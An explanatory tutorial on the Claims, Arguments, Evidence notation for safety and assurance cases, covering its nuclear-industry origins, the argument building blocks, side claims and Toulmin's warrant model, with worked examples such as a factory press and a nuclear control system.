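# Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE): building and checking an assurance argument

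## What an assurance case is and what its three elements mean

An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The property can be security, reliability or resilience. When it is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case, which is the older term. Adelard, a London consultancy, worked with City, University of London to develop Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation for writing assurance cases. The writer starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until a test report, an analysis or some other record can directly support or refute each one.

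Engineers write assurance cases for systems whose failure can kill people or do serious damage, such as reactor protection systems or air traffic control. No single measurement establishes that a reactor is safe. The evidence is spread across hazard studies, design drawings, test logs and maintenance records, which different teams produced for different reasons. An assurance case joins this evidence into reasoning that an outsider can check. It should also focus on the product rather than the effort put into it. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) give this as a slogan in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

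These two engineers, both of Adelard, also wrote the customary definition of a safety case. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines it as "a documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and valid argument" for the adequate safety of a system in a given application and environment. A safety case therefore explains in writing why a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. A case for a protection system at one reactor does not cover the same equipment at another plant, and "adequate" means that some risk remains. "Convincing" and "valid" are separate requirements because people can be persuaded by bad reasoning or fail to follow sound reasoning.

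Bloomfield and Bishop note that when the UK Ministry of Defence revised its safety standard 00-56, it put the "structured argument" first and made the body of evidence its support. That order is better because test reports, however many there are, do not make a case until someone has worked out what follows from them.

The wider term, assurance case, also covers systems and subsystems that affect safety only indirectly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that people still need justified confidence that a subsystem meets its requirements, even where its failure would not directly hurt anyone.

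### Who writes, reads and accepts a case

The organisation that runs the hazardous system writes the case. In British nuclear regulation, for example, the "dutyholder" owns the case under *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rewrote in June 2026. For a licensed site, the dutyholder is the company holding the licence, and it keeps the legal responsibility even when contractors do much of the work.

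Most of the readers also work for the dutyholder. Operators and maintainers need to know the limits within which they must run the plant, managers need an honest account of the risks before they make decisions, and technical staff have to keep the document up to date. Among the outside readers, an independent assessor checks the evidence for conflicts of interest and narrow views that a single team may not notice in itself. Condition 23 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors from the regulator, ONR, then decide whether the case is adequate. They sample it in proportion to the risk.

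Companies are tempted to write for the inspector first, because a long assessment can be very expensive. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software in the computer-based protection system at Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, took around 50 person-years, probably more effort than developing it. The assessment also delayed reactor start-up, at a cost of many millions of dollars in lost income. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator ONR announced that it wanted cases to become practical operating documents again, instead of paperwork that mainly serves the regulatory process.

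Their remedy is to begin the case along with the design. An outline case can then show that a design would be prohibitively expensive to justify while there is still time to choose another. The document changes during the project. An early version might give the planned test coverage, and a later one the coverage achieved. In its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the regulator ONR reminds its inspectors that safety also depends on carrying out the requirements that the case identifies.

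### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the firm's short introduction to the notation, includes the examples "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" and "Unit testing is complete". The first is about how the system behaves, and the second about work people have done on it. "Unit testing" alone is not a claim, because it names a topic and so cannot be true or false.

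The top claim is the claim that the whole case exists to establish, and a sub-claim is a claim offered to support another claim. An assumption is a claim that the writer asserts as true without justification.

ONR's guide defines claims a little differently, as assertions "shown to be verifiably true". Its example is that nuclear fuel will hold in its fission products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. In CAE, a statement can be a claim before anyone has shown it to be true. This suits a reviewer better, because the point of the review is to find out whether the claim holds.

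In CAE, an argument is the reasoning that joins a claim to the items directly beneath it. The word covers a single step, whereas in ordinary English the whole case is an argument. Adelard gives two examples, "argue by considering safety of subsystems" and "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards". The second asserts that the wiring conforms, which could be false. A careful writer would make that assertion a sub-claim with its own evidence, and would use the argument to explain why conforming wiring is enough.

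Bishop and Bloomfield describe three kinds of argument. Deterministic arguments apply fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as a formal proof does. Probabilistic arguments use statistics to reach a number, such as a mean time to failure. Qualitative arguments rely on rules that have only an indirect link to the property, such as a quality-management standard or the experience of the staff.

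Evidence is a record of something observed, tested, analysed or reviewed, on which a claim rests. Adelard's examples are "the hardware reliability analysis report" and "interlock design documentation". The 1998 paper also counted assumptions and sub-claims as evidence. A report is evidence only in relation to a claim. The same reliability analysis might settle a claim about how often a relay fails but be irrelevant to whether operators can read the display.

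### What the diagram looks like

A CAE diagram is a tree with the top claim at the head of the page. By convention, each claim sits in an ellipse, each argument in a box with rounded corners and each item of evidence in a plain rectangle. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) lists "is evidence for", "is sub-claim of" and "supports" as the three kinds of link between them. All three run upward, from the supporting item to the item it supports. The writer usually works in the opposite direction, starting at the top and asking what would establish each claim.

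The smallest complete example has three nodes. This one concerns a factory press with a guard door.

```
CLAIM (ellipse)
The press cannot start while its guard door is open.
      ^
      |  supports
      |
ARGUMENT (rounded box)
If the motor can draw current only through the door
switch, an open door leaves the motor without power.
      ^
      |  is evidence for
      |
EVIDENCE (rectangle)
Interlock design documentation: wiring drawing.
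```

The drawing shows that current reaches the motor only through the switch, and the argument connects that fact to the claim. Laying out the step this way also makes a gap easy to see. The drawing describes the press as designed, but the claim is about the press on the factory floor, which an electrician may have wired differently. A real case would need a further claim that the machine matches its drawing, supported by an inspection record.

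Adelard treats the argument node as optional. If the approach is straightforward or the intended audience knows it well, the writer may link the supporting items directly to the claim. Adelard still says that including the node is often good practice, and a writer should hesitate to omit it, because a plant can run for decades and what was obvious to the design team may puzzle an engineer who inherits the document.

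Later versions of the notation add structure at this point. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe one of them, Assurance 2.0, in a technical note of October 2024. It is a stricter development of CAE in which each argument node has a parent claim, one or more sub-claims and usually a side claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that larger diagrams may also contain sub-case nodes, which repeat a claim from another part of the argument, and general-purpose nodes for context.

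Much of a CAE case is in the narrative text behind each node of the diagram, where the writer defines terms, sets the scope of the claim and explains the reasoning at whatever length it needs. An evidence node normally summarises a report and links to it. Bloomfield and Bishop defend this division by arguing that context and assumptions are often too rich for boxes and arrows, and that reasoning rarely reduces to a flow chart. A reviewer who checks only the diagram therefore misses much of the case.

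### From Sizewell B to the ASCAD manual

CAE grew out of work on assessing nuclear software. In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state electricity company in England and Wales, was planning the Sizewell B reactor, and its proposal went before a public inquiry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recount that Robin Bloomfield was then working for the company on how to assess the software for the reactor's protection system. He and a colleague, Peter Froome, later founded Adelard to apply the ideas from this work.

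The first written account came from SHIP, an EU-funded research project on major industrial hazards. All software faults are design faults, so the researchers reasoned that methods for dealing with faulty software might also work for design faults in whole plants. In SHIP's safety case model, an argument linked evidence to a claim about a property of the system. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) already contains, word for word, the definition of a safety case that people usually date to 1998.

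A British nuclear research programme developed the work further. In 1997 the Ministry of Defence issued the full version of its standard 00-55, the first to explicitly require a software safety case. Adelard had drafted the standard's safety case requirements, and in 1998 it published ASCAD, its own manual for developing safety cases. Bloomfield and Bishop say the approach resembles the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument, but that they arrived at it somewhat independently.

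The demand for such a method arose because governments moved from prescriptive to goal-based safety rules. A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, such as fitting a relief valve of a certain size. A goal-based rule requires a result, such as a vessel that does not burst, and leaves the company to choose the means and show that they work. Two British documents, the 1972 Robens Report on health and safety at work and Lord Cullen's 1990 inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, did much to move regulators towards goal-based rules.

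Bloomfield and Bishop take several objections to prescriptive rules from these reports. A company that has carried out every mandated action has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and whoever set them. The rules are also based on past experience, which may be a poor or even dangerous guide where the technology is new. They reflect best practice at the time they were written and may eventually stop a company from adopting anything better.

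A regulator that no longer mandates a list of actions needs another basis for approval, and the safety case provides one. However, judging an argument takes more expertise than ticking a list. Regulators also keep some prescriptive rules. In its consultation on new assessment principles, ONR (2026) describes the British nuclear framework as "largely goal-setting", but statutory limits on radiation dose still apply.

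### Where engineers use it now

Safety cases are compulsory in several industries, including nuclear power, railways, offshore oil and military systems in Britain, but this does not make CAE compulsory. ONR, the nuclear regulator, expects a case to set out a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence, the same three terms that CAE uses. Yet it prescribes no terminology or form of presentation, and it tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. A nuclear operator could therefore satisfy ONR with well-organised prose and no CAE diagram.

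The June 2026 guide left the standard for cases essentially unchanged. The only real addition is that dutyholders are now expected to disclose where they have used artificial intelligence in drafting or analysis. The draft assessment principles still link claims to evidence in the same way, and ONR planned to publish the final text by the end of 2026.

Figures for the use of CAE itself are less reliable. City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, a submission to a national assessment of research, cites Adelard's count of more than 300 organisations that use its case-editing software, ASCE, at least half of them with CAE. ASCE also supports Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main alternative to CAE. The university and Adelard both benefit from a high number, and the count is hard to check from outside because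 companies keep most of their safety cases confidential.

Published guidance is stronger evidence. The university's examples include a British code of practice on security and safety in connected vehicles, and a 2018 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency on assessing software in nuclear plants. The agency's guide centres on the CAE blocks, which are five standard kinds of argument step. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the blocks from real cases. The five are concretion (making a claim more precise), decomposition (dividing it into parts), substitution (arguing from an equivalent object), calculation (computing or proving a value) and evidence incorporation (supporting a claim directly with a record).

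## Breaking the top claim into sub-claims that evidence can settle

No test report can settle the claim "the system is adequately safe". One failure would not disprove it, because "adequately" allows for some failures, and even a thousand successful trials would not prove it. Bloomfield and colleagues had this problem in their outline case for an autonomous vehicle. They call its top claim, that the "system meets key properties", vague because it does not specify whether the system is one vehicle or a whole mobility service, or which properties are key. The answers would differ between a slow vehicle on a restricted site and a self-driving car on a motorway.

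Breaking the top claim into smaller ones makes it easier to check, but at every step the smaller claims may leave out part of the claim they are meant to support. A case can therefore have excellent evidence for all of its lowest-level claims and still fail to establish the top claim.

### Writing a usable claim

A usable claim names an object, a property, an environment, a period and a threshold. Take the factory press with the guard door again. "The press is safe" names an object and, loosely, a property. A better version, with invented figures, might be:

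> Until its five-year overhaul, press 7, wired to issue C of its drawing, starts a stroke while its guard door is open no more than once in 100,000 door openings during production and cleaning.

A reviewer can now raise specific objections. The claim covers production and cleaning but leaves out maintenance, when fitters may bypass the door switch on purpose. A reviewer could also challenge the threshold. If operators open the door 200 times a day, one failure in 100,000 openings means an unwanted stroke about every 500 days, which few factory managers would accept.

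Mentioning issue C fixes the configuration, which matters because the same press with different wiring might behave differently. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015) write a claim as P(X, C, E), meaning that object X has property P in configuration C and environment E. When the configuration and environment stay the same throughout a step, the short form P(X) is enough.

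Some claims need fewer details. "The wiring matches the drawing" needs no threshold, but it does need a date, because an electrician may alter the wiring later. But every claim should make only one assertion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, ask for "atomic propositions", statements that are true or false as a whole. "The interlock is fail-safe and the operators understand it" is two claims, and the same evidence could support one and refute the other.

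### The building blocks and their side claims

Once the top claim is usable, the writer has to choose a first step. In earlier CAE cases, writers joined claims in whatever pattern they liked, and readers found the results hard to compare. Bloomfield and Netkachova derived the CAE blocks from real cases in the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors, partly to standardise how people present cases. Netkachova and colleagues report that the blocks could capture "most of what was being expressed" in those cases, but they do not state how many cases they reviewed, how they chose them or what the blocks failed to capture. The list is therefore best read as a summary of common practice by people who know it well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, count six blocks, having added one for arguing that a claim is false.

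To help people choose a block, Netkachova and colleagues drew the "Helping Hand", a hand labelled with hints and questions about the blocks. It is meant to replace the open question of what to do next with the easier question of which block to use. They report early use of the blocks in drafting guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency and in a master's course at City University London, but no comparison of cases written with and without the blocks.

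In the blocks, a claim connects only to an argument node. Adelard otherwise allows writers to link evidence directly to a claim as a shortcut, but the blocks don't. Each claim has exactly one argument beneath it, although one sub-claim or item of evidence may support several arguments.

Any block can have a side claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. Earlier texts call it a side-warrant. Logically, it is one more sub-claim, since the step fails if the side claim or any other sub-claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers should examine them openly. The writer can support a side claim with its own evidence, move it to a separate case or record it as an assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outline diagrams to save space, but they add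 that a real case would have to state and justify them.

### Concretion

Concretion replaces a claim P(X) with a more precise claim P₁(X₁), giving the property P, the object X or both a definite meaning. This step usually comes near the top of a case, where the claims are most general. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of replacing "the system is secure" with the claim that it is secure against specific threats.

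*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how a safety requirement in civil aviation can be turned into a number. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. A modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, and an average flight lasts about 90 minutes, so the whole fleet flies for up to 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. For less than one such failure in that time, the rate must be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

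The side claim for a concretion is that anyone who accepts the precise claim has good reason to accept the general one. In the aviation example, this depends on the estimates of fleet size and flight length, and on whether the definition of a catastrophic failure covers every event the public would call a catastrophe. Regulations, accident records and agreement among the people affected can support the side claim.

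A mistake in this step is particularly dangerous because all the later work addresses the precise claim. Tests can show that a system meets its specification without revealing that the specification is wrong. In *Safety Justification Frameworks*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that the rest of the development reproduces any error in the requirements. They add that experience with highly reliable computer systems in every industrial sector shows that such errors are a significant cause of failure.

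A precise claim can still be untestable in practice. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century, so the writer has to break the claim down further.

### Decomposition

Decomposition divides a claim into parts. If a system X consists of parts X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, the writer supports the claim P(X) with the sub-claims P(X₁), P(X₂), …, P(Xₙ). The side claim is that X consists of those parts and nothing else, and that if P holds for every part, it holds for the whole.

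The parts need not be physical. Rushby paraphrases Adelard's list of decompositions and adds one of his own, decomposition by hazard. This table adds three examples about a press to his.

| Kind | What the writer divides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The system, making the same claim about each part | No software component raises a runtime exception, so the program raises none |
| Architecture | The work between the overall design and the parts | The design stops faults spreading, so each part can rely on fairly benign surroundings |
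| Property | The property itself | Security becomes confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Environment | The surroundings | An aircraft on the ground, in the air and in transition between them |
| Function | What the system does | A press clamps the sheet, then stamps it |
| Mode | Its ways of operating | Take-off, climb and cruise |
| Configuration | Its versions or set-ups | A press fitted with either of its two dies |
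| Phase | Its life over time | The operation of a reactor, then its disposal |
| Hazard | The ways it could do harm | A press could crush a hand, give an electric shock, or both at once |

Rushby is surprised that Adelard's list omitted hazard, since it is one of the most common ways to organise a safety argument. He suggests that Adelard may have counted it under environment. Bishop and colleagues' shorter list of methods covers hazards under "enumeration", which means identifying the relevant items and then supplying evidence for each.

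A decomposition fails if every sub-claim could be true while the claim above them is false. The claim that a program raises no runtime exceptions can be split by component, because every exception arises in some component. Safety does not distribute over parts in this way, because it depends on how they work together. Rushby points out that nobody can show an aircraft to be safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. An aircraft made of perfectly good parts can still crash because the crew loaded too much weight in the tail.

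The sub-claims may also differ from each other and from the claim above. Rushby's example is a system that has to respond within 10 milliseconds and has three subsystems, limited to 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The limits add up to 9 milliseconds, so the mechanism that joins the subsystems can add at most 1. The side claim should state this condition and also that each subsystem runs only once per response, which is easy to overlook. If the second subsystem has to repeat its work, the total could reach 13 milliseconds even though every subsystem stays within its own limit each time it runs.

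#### A split that follows the software

Bishop and colleagues work through a longer example, a simplified control system for a nuclear plant. The system has one computer and is meant to guarantee some condition in the plant. They first divide the top claim into two sub-claims: that the specification is adequate to guarantee the condition, and that the software implements the specification correctly.

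Part of the second claim is that the software correctly performs the required functions. The software consists of an operating system and an application. The operating system works in cycles of fixed length, and in each cycle it does the following:

1. It reads the input boards and puts the values at set places in memory.
2. It starts the application and waits for it to finish.
3. It takes the results from set places in memory and writes them to the output boards.
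4. It deals with any requests from the operators and then tests itself.

Bishop and colleagues use eight sub-claims, where a hasty writer might claim only that the operating system works and that the application works. Three cover the reading, starting and writing in the first three steps. Another is that the operating system keeps to its fixed cycle and that events in the plant do not alter its behaviour. Two more limit the side effects of the operators' requests and of the self-tests, either of which might otherwise corrupt a value the application needs.

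A simple list of parts would miss the remaining two sub-claims. One is that the application reads its inputs from the memory locations where the operating system puts them, and writes its results to the locations the operating system reads. If the two programs used different addresses for even one value, each could meet its own specification and the plant would still receive the wrong signal. The other sub-claim is that the binary code on the machine is consistent with the source code the engineers analysed.

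This split depends on knowing how the software works. Bishop and colleagues say that in a rigorous case the writer would relate each decomposition to a model of the system's design. They also warn that a design can introduce new hazards. For example, if a second computer is added as a backup, the two may disagree. So at each level the case needs a further claim that the developers have identified and dealt with the hazards arising from the design.

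#### Which split comes first

A writer can often divide the same claim in several ways, and the order of the divisions matters. Bloomfield and colleagues divided their vehicle case by the system's architecture first, then applied properties such as timing and reliability where each one made sense. They had considered starting with the properties, but some, including safety, belong to the whole system and may have no meaning for a single component. They also found that some claims about components do not come from dividing the top claim. A claim about a supplier, for example, may support another part of the case.

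#### Splitting by hazard

When a claim is split by hazard, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the sub-claims cover the hazards both singly and in combination. A system may be able to handle a fire or a power cut alone, but if its pumps are electric, it may not be able to handle a fire during a power cut. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two hazards therefore need three sub-claims, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. A writer might add a fourth, for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence.

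Three hazards make seven combinations and ten make 1,023, so nobody argues them all separately. Teams usually group the combinations and justify the grouping in the side claim. A well-accepted method of hazard analysis, applied diligently, can provide evidence for completeness, though it shows only that the team searched properly, not that they found every hazard.

### Substitution

Substitution supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another. In the notation, the writer establishes Q(Y) and concludes P(X), using a side claim that the two are equivalent. Strictly, the step requires only that P(X) is true if Q(Y) is true.

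Rushby gives three typical uses of substitution. Medical device makers use it when they ask the US Food and Drug Administration to clear a new product under its 510(k) procedure because the product is "substantially equivalent" to another. Engineers use it after an upgrade to argue that what was true of the old version is still true of the new one. They also use it to apply a result from a model to the real system.

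The press needs this last kind of substitution, from its wiring drawing to the machine on the factory floor. The side claim is that the machine matches the drawing. The last sub-claim in the nuclear example serves the same purpose, since it lets the engineers apply what they learned from the source code to the program that runs.

Two objects are equivalent only with respect to particular properties. A new infusion pump may have the same motor as the old one and deliver fluid at the same rate, but if its software is new, the old pump's record can't be used to predict how often nurses will enter the wrong dose. The side claim should therefore name the property and explain why the differences between the two objects do not affect it.

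Large cases often contain a chain of substitutions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the typical argument as moving from claims about high-level models to claims about lower-level models and finally to claims about the implementation. At each step, the two descriptions may fail to match. Bloomfield and Rushby also use substitution just above the evidence, to move from what a test measured to what the result means.

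### Calculation

Calculation supports a claim about a value by working it out from other values. The writer claims that property Q of system X has the value b, and that b = F(a₁, a₂, … aᵢ), where the sub-claims supply the values a₁ to aᵢ. Rushby's example is the average time a computer takes to retrieve an item of data. The answer depends on how long retrieval takes from the fast cache, how long it takes from the slower main memory, and how often the item is in the cache:

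T = h × t(cache) + (1 − h) × t(memory)

Suppose the cache takes 2 nanoseconds, main memory takes 50, and the item is in the cache 90 per cent of the time. The average access time is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.8 nanoseconds.

The side claim is that the formula fits the system and that its values all apply to the same conditions. Netkachova and colleagues write the same environment and configuration into every term of the calculation. In the example, the engineers must therefore measure all three values under the load that the computer will have in service. If they measured h during a light test and it is really 70 per cent in service, the true average is 16.4 nanoseconds, more than double the calculated figure, even though the arithmetic was right. An average is also the wrong quantity if the claim above sets a limit for each retrieval.

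The 10-millisecond example could equally well be written as a calculation in which F adds up the times. The choice of block makes little difference there, because both versions must include the condition about the joining mechanism.

The block also covers proof, where a writer claims that a model or design has some property because a computer has checked a mathematical proof of it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have specialists carry out long proofs with their own tools and to record only the result in the case, as evidence for a claim such as "source code x satisfies specification y". This keeps the argument short enough to read, but the writer must then also show that the tools are reliable and that the specialists used them correctly.

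### When to stop

The breakdown is complete when evidence can directly support or refute every leaf of the tree, meaning every claim with no sub-claim beneath it. The simplest way to test a leaf is to name an observation that would refute it. If nobody can name one, the claim is still too vague.

"The operators are well trained" fails the test because, if one operator mishandled an emergency, the training department could reply that one lapse does not make the whole crew badly trained. "Every operator on the current roster has stopped the press within two seconds in a drill this year" passes, because a single name on the roster without a drill record refutes it.

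The opposite problem is a precise claim that no practical observation could support. Suppose a leaf claim says that the probability of some hazard is below one in a million per year. Ten years without an incident would be little evidence for that rate over one in a thousand, because even at one in a thousand the chance of ten years without an incident is about 99 per cent. The writer should break the claim down further, into claims about the failures that would have to coincide to cause the hazard, since some of those failures happen often enough to be counted.

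A claim can also be split too far. If a program has 400 requirements, one claim that every requirement has a passing test, supported by one coverage report, is easier to review than 400 separate claims. A reviewer can already refute the single claim by finding one requirement without a passing test.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow four things at the bottom of a finished argument: evidence, an assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a doubt that the developers have examined and accepted. Any other unsupported claim shows that the work is unfinished. Their "stopping condition" for the whole case is that its developers and assessors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Having sound items at the bottom is not enough to meet this condition, because the doubt may be about a side claim higher up.

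### Independent arguments for one claim

When no single line of reasoning is strong enough, a writer may support a claim with two or more independent arguments, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. The rules for blocks allow only one argument node beneath a claim, so the writer makes each leg a sub-claim and joins them with a decomposition.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that cannot run in normal operation. Such code is a hazard because a fault might make it run, with unpredictable results. One leg of the argument rests on testing, and the other on static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. The two methods have different weaknesses, so one may detect a problem that the other misses.

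Bloomfield and Rushby hold that each leg removes some of the concerns about the claim, and that the writer may draw the conclusion only if both legs are sound. They reject the view, which some people hold, that the legs are alternatives and a reader who dislikes one can rely on the other.

They then quantify the benefit. Confidence here means an assessor's own estimate of the probability that a claim is true. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident from testing and 90 per cent confident from static analysis, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. If the two legs are independent, the doubts multiply, so 0.05 × 0.10 leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent and a confidence of 99.5 per cent.

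All this depends on the side claim that the legs are diverse and independent. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident of that, the method multiplies 99.5 by 0.9 to get about 89.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to show that diversity adds little when the side claim is weak. The result is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone because the multiplication counts the case in which the legs are related as zero. Their report also gives a more sensible figure for legs that overlap heavily, where the combined confidence is at least that of the stronger leg, here 95 per cent. A writer who cannot defend independence should claim only that 95 per cent.

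Legs of an argument can be related in ways that are easy to overlook. If the testers and the static analysts worked from the same faulty specification, both may have missed the same fault.

A split by hazard looks the same in the diagram, but each sub-claim covers its own share of the risk, and the others don't make up for a weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the first hazard alone accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, the second alone for 30 per cent and all other cases for 10 per cent. With confidence of 90, 95 and 80 per cent in the three sub-claims, the weighted average is 90.5 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the sub-claims all address the same concern or each address a different one.

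### Common errors

A common fault is a list of hazards that nobody has shown to be complete. One of Adelard's sample claims is "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". A team that had found only two out of ten hazards could make this claim truthfully, because "identified" limits it to the hazards the team found. The claim therefore needs a second one about how thoroughly the team searched.

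The same sentence has another fault if a writer relies on it alone, because it is about a log. Claims about documents and methods are tempting because the evidence for them is easy to collect. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a plan exists and carries the right signatures, and still not know how the machine will behave. In Bishop and colleagues' nuclear example, an argument that the specification complies with suitable standards would typically not mention the plant condition that the system is there to guarantee.

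Bishop and colleagues value claims about method mainly because they give readers reason to trust the other evidence, for example by showing that the testers tested the right subsystem and recorded the results properly. Compliance with design principles can also reduce how much is left to argue. If the design separates critical equipment from the rest, the detailed argument about behaviour can focus on the critical equipment.

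Rushby examines a case in which a claim about method sits in the wrong place. It is an example from the community standard for Goal Structuring Notation, and it concerns an unspecified control system. The top claim has two supports. One is about hazards. The other is about the software's integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that determines how rigorously engineers must develop it, with 4 the strictest. In outline, the original and his revision look like this:

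```
ORIGINAL
The control system is acceptably safe to operate.
   The system eliminates or sufficiently mitigates all
   identified hazards.
      H1: eliminated             (formal verification)
      H2: below 10^-6 per year   (fault tree analysis)
      H3: below 10^-3 per year   (fault tree analysis)
   The software's integrity level suits the hazards.
      Primary system: level 4    (process evidence)
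      Secondary system: level 2  (process evidence)

REVISED
The control system is acceptably safe to operate.
Assumption: H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards.
      H1: eliminated             (formal verification)
      H2: below 10^-6 per year   (fault tree analysis,
          assuming primary software at level 4)
      H3: below 10^-3 per year   (fault tree analysis,
          assuming secondary software at level 2)
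```

Rushby objects that the two main supports in the original are different kinds of claim, one about hazards and the other about a method, with nothing to connect them. If the system already deals with every hazard, it is unclear what the software claim adds. If the software affects the hazards, it should appear in the argument about them, but it is absent from the analyses of H2 and H3.

He suspects that the subsystems behind H2 and H3 contain software. A fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it, and it needs a failure rate for each. If he is right, the integrity levels would be the reason for believing the rates assumed for the software. The revision therefore states the integrity levels as assumptions of each analysis, still supported by the process evidence. A reader can now see that the figure for H2 would lose its support if the primary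 software fell short of level 4.

Rushby admits that he is guessing at the system's structure, because the example does not describe it. If the software were a source of hazards rather than a means of controlling them, the case would need a different revision. His version also keeps a fault that he points out in the original. It treats H1, H2 and H3 one at a time and has no claim about two of them occurring together.

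## The warrant: why the evidence entitles one to the claim

Rushby objected to the control system example because nothing connected the software's integrity levels to the hazards. The case lacked a warrant, the rule or reason that entitles a reader to infer the claim from the evidence. Without one, a reviewer can agree that every test report is accurate and still have no reason to accept the claim the reports are meant to support. Bloomfield and Bishop thought this fault was common, and described the argumentation in the safety cases they knew in 2010 as "seldom explicit".

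### Toulmin's six elements

The term "warrant" comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), in which Stephen Toulmin complained that formal logic fits few of the arguments people actually have. In formal logic, conclusions follow with certainty, whereas a doctor or a judge usually reaches a conclusion that holds "probably" or "presumably". Toulmin proposed a layout with six elements instead. One of his examples is about the religion of a man called Petersen.

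Suppose someone claims that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. Asked how they know, they answer that he is a Swede, which is the grounds for the claim. The listener may accept this and still ask what being Swedish has to do with religion. The speaker now needs a warrant, in this case that a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. If the listener doubts that too, the speaker can offer backing, such as the proportion of Catholics among Swedes. Two more elements limit the conclusion. A qualifier gives its strength, and a rebuttal names the exceptions. Written out in order, with an invented exception, the six elements make one long sentence:

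```
GROUNDS     Petersen is a Swede;
WARRANT     since a Swede is almost certainly not a Catholic,
BACKING     because fewer than 2% of Swedes are Catholics,
QUALIFIER   it follows, almost certainly,
CLAIM       that Petersen is not a Catholic,
REBUTTAL    unless he grew up in a Catholic family.
```

The grounds are about Petersen alone, but the warrant covers every Swede. Toulmin compared this to the difference between questions of fact and questions of law in a court. A witness can establish what the defendant did, but the court needs a law to conclude that it was a crime.

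Five of the six elements have a counterpart in CAE. The table applies all six to the press from the earlier sections, whose case still needed a claim that the machine matches its wiring drawing. The details are invented.

| Toulmin's element | Counterpart in CAE | Press 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | The press is wired as issue C of its drawing shows |
| Grounds | The evidence or sub-claims beneath the claim | An inspection record of 3 March lists no differences |
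| Warrant | The reasoning in the argument node | An electrician who traces every wire against the drawing will find any difference |
| Backing | Whatever supports that reasoning | In a trial, the electrician found every fault that a colleague had planted |
| Qualifier | None | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | A side claim that rules the exception out | Unless someone has altered the wiring since 3 March |

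Rushby points out that Toulmin's diagram, turned on its side, looks much like a single CAE step. Toulmin did not chain his steps together, but later writers did so by using the claim of one step as the grounds for the next.

CAE has no node for the qualifier, so a claim that follows with certainty looks the same in the diagram as one that is only likely. Rushby wants writers to label every step that falls short of proof. A CAE writer negates the rebuttal, turning the exception "unless someone has altered the wiring" into the side claim "nobody has altered the wiring". This is stricter than Toulmin's layout because the side claim needs evidence, whereas a speaker using Toulmin's layout can mention an exception without ruling it out.

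Backing is easy to neglect. Michael Holloway of NASA gives an example in which a teenager asks his father whether a friend, Tim, may drive him to a game. The case that Tim is a safe driver rests on four points: he meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life at the moment might make him drive worse than usual. The father could accept all four and still wonder whether they are the right points to consider. Research on what makes young men crash would settle the question, but including all of it would overwhelm the case.

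In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend developing such material as a separate "theory" that the case refers to. Specialists can review the theory once, and other cases can reuse it. The case must still show that the theory applies to this driver or this machine.

Bloomfield and Bishop say they developed CAE "somewhat independently" of Toulmin, but Rushby reports that the developers of CAE and GSN explicitly acknowledge a debt to Toulmin. Both can be true if Adelard's engineers reached the basic structure on their own and adopted his vocabulary later. The vocabulary is certainly his, since the CAE blocks originally had a "side-warrant" and an optional "backing".

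### Three places to write a warrant

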